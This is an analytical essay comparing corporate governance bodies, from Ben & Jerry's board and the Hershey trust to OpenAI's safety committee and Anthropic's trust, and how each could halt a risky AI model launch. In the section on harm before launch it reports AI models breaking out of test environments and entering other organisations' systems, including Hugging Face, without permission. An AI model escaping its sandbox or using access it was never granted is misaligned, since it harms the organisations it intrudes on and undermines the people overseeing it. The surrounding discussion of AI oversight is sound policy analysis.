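These directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most of the board reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else the contracts did not give the board. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported.

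For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board's side in a later lawsuit, the chief executive wanted to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would go against the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. If that account is right, an insulated body stopped a business decision just by objecting to it, but Unilever might describe the events differently.

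### The fight over sales in the occupied territories

In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

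Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had to send NBC their own statement saying that the published one did not reflect their position. They had authority over what the brand stood for, but the staff who ran the website worked for the chief executive.

The backlash fell mostly on Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. The company quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The boycott explains only part of this, since Unilever published disappointing results in the same week.

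In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued on 5 July, after the deal had closed. Under the 2000 merger agreement, a breach was to be treated as causing irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. But Judge Andrew Carter refused one in August, finding that the board had not shown such harm.

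Unilever's shareholders also sued, saying it should have warned them about the boycott. Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever did not have to disclose the 2020 resolution by Ben & Jerry's board, because it had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. On that reading, Unilever was free not to implement the resolution.

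The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever promised, among other things, $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever then refused her choices, and an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking the board's statements about Gaza and, in later filings, about Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

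### How the owner changed the board

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum had no right to dismiss the Class I directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, forced out Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Both remaining members had links to the parent company or Unilever.

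The former directors challenged these changes in their existing lawsuit, and the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined them. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he reasoned that the merger agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and two claims about missed payments survive in full.

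The ruling matters to anyone drafting such an arrangement. The directors had detailed written rights, but when the owner interfered with those rights, a court decided that the directors mostly could not sue over it themselves. The company could have sued, but by then only the owner's appointees remained on its board.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, reports that they have experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech, so they may not be docile. But under the 2000 terms, the existing Class I directors would have chosen them, and none were left.

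The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the new directors had joined improperly and that the dispute was about the company's "heart and soul". A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement requires. The foundation had already warned that it might be unable to keep operating without the funding that Unilever cut off in 2025. Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

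Mittal is now suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum has called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports.

### Hershey, 2002: trustees who wanted to sell

At Hershey, the insulated body itself acted for financial reasons, and a state official stopped it. The chocolate maker's controlling shareholder is a charitable trust that funds a boarding school for needy children. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. They had a good reason, since a fall in Hershey's shares could have hurt the school badly. Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments in 2016, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

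Klick and Sitkoff (2008) report in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

The town of Hershey, which depended on the company, objected, as did Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor. Komoroski, in *The Hershey Trust's quest to diversify*, explains that Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts in the state, to make the trustees show why they should not need the court's approval to sell. The court barred the sale on 4 September. The trustees gave up on the sale soon afterwards, and the shares fell to $65. Judge Warren Morgan later lifted the injunction as moot but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell, according to PLANSPONSOR's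 *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*.

Klick and Sitkoff measured the cost of blocking the sale with an event study, which compares a share's actual movement with the movement expected from the wider market and attributes the difference to the news. On this measure, the announcement of the sale raised Hershey's shares by over 25%, and the cancellation lowered them by nearly 12%. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. This figure covers only the cost to investors and doesn't account for what the town would have lost if a buyer had closed its factories.

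Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have opposed the sale but calls the state's and courts' handling of it outrageous. The trust document named a school for poor children, while Fisher was defending a local economy.

Hershey is relevant to OpenAI because attorneys general also enforce OpenAI's safety commitments. An attorney general can stop a transaction within weeks if the plan is public and the official cares enough, but the official may care about something other than the mission. An attorney general who could halt a sale to protect local jobs could, in another election year, side with a company against directors whose caution was putting jobs at risk.

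### Danish foundations that own companies

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk's foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's capital and has about three quarters of the votes. The foundations fund their grants with dividends from their large stakes, so, like the OpenAI Foundation, they gain when their companies do well.

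Economists have asked whether foundation-owned companies suffer from the lack of an ordinary owner. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, carried less debt and replaced their managers less often.

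These comparisons cannot fully separate the foundation's effect from the quality of the company it received, because founders are more likely to leave a foundation a thriving brewery than a failing one. Low debt is also only financial caution, and a company that borrows little can still rush a product to market.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) has a finding that is more useful for OpenAI, whose two boards largely overlap. Among Danish foundation-owned companies, the more profitable ones tended to have more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management. This result is about profit, so it does not prove that separate boards would make safer decisions, but it weakens the argument that a foundation has to share its directors with the company to run it well.

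Novo Nordisk also shows roughly how fast appointment power works. In October 2025 its foundation, unhappy with how the company was responding to competition in obesity drugs, wanted more new directors than the board would accept. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors agreed to leave. Shareholders elected replacements on 14 November, just over three weeks after the company announced the change, and the foundation's own chair took over the board. The foundation had most of the votes and met little resistance, so probably few board replacements would go more smoothly.

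### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and promised its founders an ethics board. According to Olson (2021), in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, the founders then spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. They thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

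DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in spring 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Ethical review of DeepMind's work went to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives, so those executives were reviewing their own employer's products.

DeepMind's case shows that timing matters in bargaining over control. The founders of Ben & Jerry's got their board while Unilever still needed a deal. DeepMind's founders made their request to a parent company that could refuse, because it already owned DeepMind and paid for its research. The case cannot show how the proposed overseers would have used their power, since they never held any.

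### Fried's case against guardians whom nobody can dismiss

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Most critics expect guardians to do too little because the company needs investors' money, but Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that the missions are too vague for pay to keep guardians faithful to them. A company can reward a manager for profits, but nobody can measure how much a guardian has benefited humanity. If investors cannot dismiss guardians either, nothing corrects one who makes a serious mistake. Such a guardian may both hurt investors and defeat the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

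Fried and Reiter find double trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the two companies whose guardians they call fully insulated. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted their ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger, who had held a licence that could expire, ended up owning the business there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned, most of them left, and safety-minded researchers eventually left too. Fried and Reiter are not reassured by Hershey or Novo Nordisk, because guardians who need profits to pay for a school or for medical research want much the same thing as investors.

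They prefer Anthropic's trust as it stood before the listing, with the shareholder override, which they call a kill switch. They expect investors not to override the trustees when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. OpenAI's investors have no such switch and have to rely on the guardians' good judgement.

Fried and Reiter are more careful than their phrase "spectacular failure" suggests. They concede that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's investors had a switch. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies achieve much, since competitors can pursue the projects those companies give up.

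### Replies to Fried

The directors of Ben & Jerry's had less power than "fully insulated" implies. Unilever appointed the chief executive, controlled the money and transferred the Israeli business without the board's consent. Magnum then removed the directors by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that the move's legality is disputed and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for over four years. That is fair, but the boycott failed because the owner could bypass the directors, who might have succeeded with more power. The case therefore supports giving directors clearer powers at least as well as it supports giving investors a switch.

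Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside the company's historical mission, which they describe as sustainability, support for nonprofits, philanthropy and opposition to certain ingredients. But the articles of incorporation they quote commit the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and a director could reasonably think that this covered the occupied territories. The same sentence calls the mission "nonpartisan", which helps Unilever's case. Because the wording supports both sides, each could accuse the other of breaking the agreement. OpenAI's undefined phrase "safety and security" could lead to the same kind of dispute.

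OpenAI fits the theory less well than Ben & Jerry's. The directors who testified in 2026 said they could not trust the chief executive, so when safety researchers later left, that was a bad consequence of his dismissal but not exactly the opposite of what it was meant to achieve. Those researchers also left over many months and may have had other reasons.

Other commentators blame the owner, Magnum. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) accuses it of breaking a promise to its shareholders to manage its brands responsibly, and notes that Greenfield resigned in protest after 47 years. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that some of those shareholders fear the conflict will damage the brand and have asked how Magnum will preserve the board's independence. So investors do not always see guardians as a burden.

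The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes it discusses. Its account of the boycott also draws heavily on Unilever's court filings. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, and the main events are not in doubt, but two failures are limited evidence for a general rule.

Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that insulated people can misjudge a situation and that somebody should be able to correct them. The case for giving investors that job is weaker when the decision is a short halt, because a committee can lift it. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, had publicly taken a side in a bitter political conflict, and they could not undo that by changing their minds four weeks later.

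### From ice cream to a decision made in days

The directors of Ben & Jerry's gave more than 17 months' notice that the licence would end, and Unilever found a way around the decision in 11. A halt on a model can take effect the same day, which leaves managers and investors much less time to get around it. But if managers release the model first, the committee will be asking a court to undo something that has already happened, as the Ben & Jerry's board was in July 2022.

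Courts are too slow to help a committee stop a launch. The lawsuit that the Ben & Jerry's directors filed in November 2024 took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could proceed. GPT-6 Astra, by comparison, went from the first warning to release in less than four weeks. If managers ignored a committee's halt order, the committee would need employees to obey it that week, because a court might not rule for two years.

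Knowing when to act was also easier in the older cases than it is likely to be with AI models. Anyone could find out where Zinger sold ice cream, and the Hershey trustees announced their plan publicly. An AI model's dangers may show up only in confidential tests. The Ben & Jerry's and Hershey cases don't show how well part-time directors cope with that.

Evidence about the methods owners use carries over better to AI companies, because those methods depend little on the product. The owner of an AI company, like the owner of an ice cream company, can rewrite the eligibility rules, cut off money, transfer an asset or publish a statement the board has rejected.

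The Danish figures on profit and survival apply least well to AI model releases. OpenAI's committee could be the last check on a dangerous new model, but Novo Nordisk's foundation has never had to be the last check on a dangerous product, because a drug company must convince a public regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

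## What the cases share and where they differ

In a hypothetical week at either OpenAI or Anthropic, testers finish evaluating a new model on Monday, and managers want to launch it on Friday. Most of the testers think its safeguards are good enough, but a few believe it could help a small group make a biological weapon. A competitor launched a similar model on Sunday, and customers want to know when the company will release its own.

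### The week at OpenAI

On Monday the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who recommend whether a model is safe enough. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee probably hears about the model before Friday, since its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified about a "final review". OpenAI has not published when that review happens, or whether managers must tell the committee that some testers disagreed. If the papers arrive on Thursday evening and describe the risk as acceptable, the members have one night to find out about the disagreement.

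Altman and the committee can each stop the launch. If the contract between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group requires the committee's approval for this release, the company has to wait until the members agree. Otherwise, the members have to order a halt before Friday if they want to stop it. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which applies. The resolution that sets out the committee's authority is also unpublished. It presumably specifies how many members must agree and whether Kolter could hold up a launch alone while the others are travelling.

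An order could take effect within hours, and the committee can lift it. Shareholders cannot vote on it. The Foundation's board could perhaps replace a member who refused to yield, but the procedure for that is not public either. If Altman launched the model despite the order, the attorneys general could sue and OpenAI Group's directors could dismiss him, but customers would already be using the model.

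### The week at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the results go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together. The trustees reportedly hear about launches in advance, but Anthropic's policy does not guarantee this, and the company has not said how much notice they usually get. They receive a Risk Report only after the two officers have approved it, and there may be no report due that week. The worried testers have no official way to reach the trust.

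The trustees cannot order a halt. Their right of approval would apply only if managers cited Sunday's launch in a Risk Report, and managers can cite their own safeguards instead.

The board could also vote to postpone the launch, though the managers do not appear to need its permission. With only days to act, the trust's influence over that vote would depend on the directors it chose months earlier. Suppose all seven seats are filled and the board meets on Wednesday. Two of the trust's four directors vote for a delay, but the other two join the remaining three directors, and the board backs the launch 5–2. The trustees could remove the two who voted for the launch, but the board would still back it 3–2. To get a 4–3 vote for a delay, the trustees would need two replacements who could join the board, study the evidence and be persuaded by it before Friday. They may also need somebody else's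 approval to fill one of the seats.

If the board ordered a delay, it could reverse the order with another vote. The founders and other shareholders could not directly dismiss the trust's directors. They might be able to override the trust itself under the agreement that Anthropic filed in October, but they would need a supermajority, which would be hard to assemble by Friday. Anthropic's rules are now mostly public, and the main unknowns are how much warning the trustees get, what managers tell them and how hard the trustees push back.

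### The five tests side by side

An insulated body needs legal power, timely information, expertise, independence and protection from being overridden. No body in the older or newer cases clearly has all five.

| Body | Legal power | Information | Expertise | Independence | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Full control of the company | Often late | Some AI knowledge, little board experience | Half its members worked there | Staff and investors forced a reversal |
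| OpenAI's committee | Can halt a release | Review before launch, timing unpublished | Two AI researchers, no known staff | Most members also direct the company | Foundation's board might replace members |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors | Regular briefings, no guaranteed notice of launches | No AI safety researcher | No shares, but managers are consulted on successors | Founders and employees might manage it |
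| Ben & Jerry's directors | Mission and brand only | Good, since sales were public | Enough for the dispute | Chose their own successors | Owner went around them, then changed the rules |
| Hershey's trustees | Controlling stake | Good | Enough for a sale | Served a school that lived on the returns | Court blocked the sale |
| Novo Nordisk's foundation | Most of the votes | Good | Enough to change the board | Gains from the company's profits | None in 2025 |
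| DeepMind's proposed overseers | None | Untested | Untested | Untested | Google refused to create the structure |

Before the listing, the main formal protection for Anthropic's trust was a high threshold for shareholder votes. Such a threshold would not have prevented any of the overrides that happened.

### Halting a launch or choosing the directors

For the hypothetical release, a power to halt is much better. The committee can stop the release with one decision, while the trustees might have to change the board's membership within three days to do the same.

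The two bodies are more evenly matched over a longer period, because Anthropic's trustees could spend the months after a bad launch looking for better directors, while OpenAI's committee could only keep refusing what the same managers proposed.

Anthropic's trust could also get much of the benefit of a halt power without new legal rights. If the four directors it elects agreed, they could pass a rule requiring board approval before any model above a certain level of ability goes on sale. The trustees couldn't order the directors to do this, but they could ask candidates for their views on it before choosing them. A tied vote would block the sale unless the chief executive could break the tie.

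### Who can enforce the rules

Two state attorneys general back OpenAI's committee, while Anthropic and its large, long-standing shareholders enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. The company and these shareholders would have more reason to sue over a delay than over a reckless launch, so Anthropic's trustees face more legal pressure to allow a launch than to delay it.

OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, but attorneys general have other interests too. The first commitment Not For Private Gain lists from California's memorandum is that OpenAI must keep its headquarters in the state. California therefore has a large local employer to protect, as Pennsylvania did with Hershey.

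Speed is a problem for any enforcer. An attorney general would probably learn about the hypothetical release on Friday, when everyone else did. Public enforcement is more useful for protecting the committee between launches, for example if OpenAI tried to take away its powers.

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their lawsuit because the contract did not let them sue on the company's behalf. OpenAI's committee is in a somewhat better position because the Foundation is a party to the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and could presumably sue the company for breaking it. But the Foundation could sue only if a majority of its directors approved, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

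### Harm before the launch

A company's engineers may have been using a model for months before anyone decides whether to release it. Blocking the release would keep the model from a group that wants a biological weapon, but it wouldn't stop a model from hiding mistakes in the company's own code or breaking out of a test.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before any release, and an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

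Authority over releases is therefore well suited to preventing misuse by customers, but poorly suited to preventing harm from models that misbehave on their own. Halting a release might even make internal harm a little more likely, because a company that cannot sell its best model still has it and would be tempted to get value from it by having it do more of the company's research.

One advantage of the trust's power is that directors can set rules for training, testing and internal use as easily as for sales. At OpenAI, one sentence in the contract could extend the committee's halt power to internal use, if that power doesn't already cover it.

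### Do part-time overseers defer to managers?

People who have power but no staff or information of their own will usually do what managers recommend. They see the risk report managers chose to send, they have another job to get back to, and they know a technical mistake could embarrass them. Formal power may then make things worse, because the public sees an approval from an independent committee and assumes that somebody checked.

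The best reply is that overseers don't have to out-argue the engineers. In the invented week, a retired general or an economist can understand that four qualified testers think a model is dangerous and nine do not. They can ask to hear from the four and refuse to approve the launch until somebody has answered them. Kolter says the committee's questions and requests for more data delayed models many times, which suggests that an unanswered question can be enough to delay a release.

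This reply works only if the overseers know that the four testers exist. It works better for a committee whose approval is required than for one that must find grounds for an order, because a committee that doesn't know whether the four are right can reasonably withhold approval but has little basis for issuing an order. Even a committee with that approval power would never approve anything if it waited for unanimity, so at some point its members have to judge whether the four are right.

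### What a lack of vetoes proves

Defenders of the trust can say that the threat of a veto may work even if the trustees never use it. If managers expect the trustees to object, they will fix a model's problems first or never propose the launch, and the public won't know that the trust had any influence. So the lack of a known veto is weak evidence that the trust is powerless.

A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence from a year without a public clash is. Suppose an observer thinks the trust is equally likely to be strong or powerless. A powerless trust never vetoes anything. A strong one rarely has to, so assume it has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a public clash. One quiet year should then lower the observer's probability that the trust is strong from 50% to about 47%, and five in a row should lower it to about 37%. These figures are invented, but with any similar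 ones, a quiet year would still be slight evidence that the trust is powerless.

The calculation is just as awkward for the trust's defenders, because a quiet year never counts in its favour. They need other evidence that managers changed their plans because of the trustees. The committee's two formal requests for delays are some evidence of its influence. The trust's defenders have only the report that its members encouraged limits on Claude Mythos Preview, and managers seem to have wanted those limits anyway.

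A threat must also be credible to deter managers. They can imagine a committee ordering a two-week halt, because it does little damage and is easy to undo. Removing several directors of a newly listed company over a single model would be a public crisis, and managers might reasonably expect five people with other careers to avoid it. The OpenAI directors' experience in 2023 probably made that expectation seem more reasonable.

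### When staff and investors refuse to accept a decision

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors got the decision reversed within five days. They could also force a board to reverse a halt on a model release. In the hypothetical week, employees can see a competitor taking their customers, and those who own shares can estimate how much money they stand to lose.

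In a letter that Fan and Nguyen quote, the OpenAI employees who revolted in 2023 told the directors that their conduct had "undermined our mission and company". An overseer therefore can't assume that staff will see the committee as defending the mission and the chief executive as threatening it, because many of them believe that building the technology is the mission.

A two-week halt, however, gives employees far less reason to resign than a dismissal did, and the testers who raised the alarm would probably welcome it. The engineers who would have to deploy the model could also refuse to do so while an order was in force.

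That support would be harder to keep during a six-month halt, and the committee would have to explain its reasons to the staff, which the directors did not do in 2023.

### Overseers who get it wrong

Jesse Fried's argument that guardians nobody can dismiss may hurt both investors and the mission also applies to the invented release. If the four worried testers are mistaken, a halt keeps a useful model from hospitals, programmers and companies trying to repair their software. The people who lose from this will never know it, so the committee would hear far less about them than about the possible victims of a launch.

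The difference in reversibility is a good argument for caution when halts are short, because a brief mistaken delay does much less harm than a mistaken approval. If the committee wrongly delays a model for two weeks, the company launches it two weeks late, but if it wrongly approves one that teaches people to make a pathogen, nobody can take back what those people have learned.

Long halts need some other check. Each halt could lapse after 30 days unless the members renew it and send their reasons to somebody outside the company, such as the attorney general. The members could still block a release, but they would have to justify each renewal with fresh evidence. Managers could simply wait for the committee to tire, so the members would need staff to prepare the renewals. This rule would still be safer than giving the decision to investors, who profit from a launch and bear only a small part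 of the harm.

### Handing the lead to a competitor

Sunday's launch supports another argument against a halt. If OpenAI or Anthropic waits, customers and money will go to a company that may care less about safety, and that company will build the next generation of models. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it replaced its promise to stop with a judgement about overall risk.

A competitor's earlier launch is a stronger argument for release when the danger is misuse by customers than when it is misbehavior by the model itself. If the competitor's model is just as helpful for making a weapon, holding back the second model prevents little harm. But if the model itself might break into other companies' computers, the competitor's launch doesn't justify releasing it, because two such models are about twice as dangerous as one.

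The length of the delay also matters. Losing a year might decide who leads the industry, but losing two weeks hardly will, and the company's researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. Some competitor has nearly always just launched something, so overseers who accept competition as a reason not to delay one launch will probably have to accept it at every later launch.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a careful project whose values fit the mission, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish the Charter, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to explain how it has prepared to keep this promise. A manager who tells the committee that OpenAI must stay ahead of everyone therefore goes further than the company's own principles. But the promise applies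 only to a careful competitor, so it doesn't cover Sunday's launch if that came from a reckless one.

The disagreement is about what a company would do with a lead. The lead is worth protecting if the company would spend the time making its models safer, and in that case a long halt has a real downside. But if the company would use the time to launch again, keeping the lead mainly benefits its shareholders.

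### Repairs to the two structures

Publishing the governing documents would be the simplest repair. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Anthropic filed its trust agreement when it listed its shares. OpenAI could publish the resolution on the committee's authority and the contract establishing the approval right, with any security details removed. Employees, officials and journalists would then know if managers had bypassed the committee, although publication wouldn't give it more power. Guaranteeing that the committee's rights survive a stock market listing would also be easier if done before investors have bought shares on other terms.

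Staff would help more on the Monday of the hypothetical release. Two or three full-time technical employees who answer only to the committee could follow a model for months, and would know which testers were worried before the final papers arrived. *Not For Private Gain* also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The committee would need its own lawyer by Thursday night to say whether the contract covers the release and how to word an order, because OpenAI's lawyers work for the company that wants to launch. Anthropic's trustees have the same needs and can already request resources, but they wouldn't have time to wait for them that week.

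Direct access to outside evaluators would give overseers a second opinion. Both companies now have outside assessors inside, and the overseers could ask to receive findings at the same time as managers. Company policy is a weak basis for such access. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third-party testing, whereas under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, the one that California can enforce, the company only "may solicit and obtain input". Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to annoy it. They would be more independent if the committee or the trust chose them, paid them and decided whether to renew their contract.

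Employees need a way to reach the overseers without going through managers. At both companies, the worried testers could write to a lawyer employed by the committee or the trust. The lawyer would check each complaint, since some would be mistaken and a few would be about office politics, and pass it on without the tester's name. Getting employees to trust this arrangement is harder. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gave its staff a reason to keep quiet, and an anonymous address will not help much if only four people could have known about a test. A promise that the company may not dismiss anyone for contacting the committee, with the committee deciding disputed cases, would help more.

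The most powerful change would be a default of no release without sign-off. Managers would then have to bring the overseers the evidence early, since silence or a missing document would delay the launch. OpenAI's approval right may already work this way. But overseers who must approve a launch every few weeks might begin to sign without reading. Limiting the rule to models that are more capable than any the company has sold, or that its testers disagree about, would keep the number of approvals manageable. A deadline of perhaps ten working days would address managers' fear that the committee might never decide.

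Fan and Nguyen would go further and change corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. This would partly answer the worry about competitors, since they would have to follow the same law. But the proposal covers only start-ups, so it would leave out Google and Meta. Investors also choose many of a start-up's directors, so a required committee could easily be less insulated from investors than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic created voluntarily.

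### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) accepted some of these ideas when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino describes four layers of checks in the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

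On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment about boards is softer, since the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

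The accord is useful where the two companies' own arrangements are weak. Its controls apply during training and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, so an auditor could have asked about the unmonitored tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It also covers several competitors at once, so each company has slightly less reason to fear being the only careful one. But it is voluntary; Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

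The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define auditors' qualifications, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks, and still keep its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that without rules, careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits and would gain from strict rules on who may do them, but the concern is sound because the audited company picks and pays the auditor.

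The auditor's report might not reach Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee, the bodies that most need it. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the trust cannot be the board committee that the accord describes. The trustees would see the findings only if the board or managers passed them on. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and it is unclear whether OpenAI will use it as the accord's committee or set up another at the company. Each company could solve this by instructing the auditor to send every report to the trust or safety committee on the day it goes to managers.

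An auditor would also have only a small part in the hypothetical release. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work in general. They do not have to approve a particular model, and the company does not have to wait for the audit before launching one. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.
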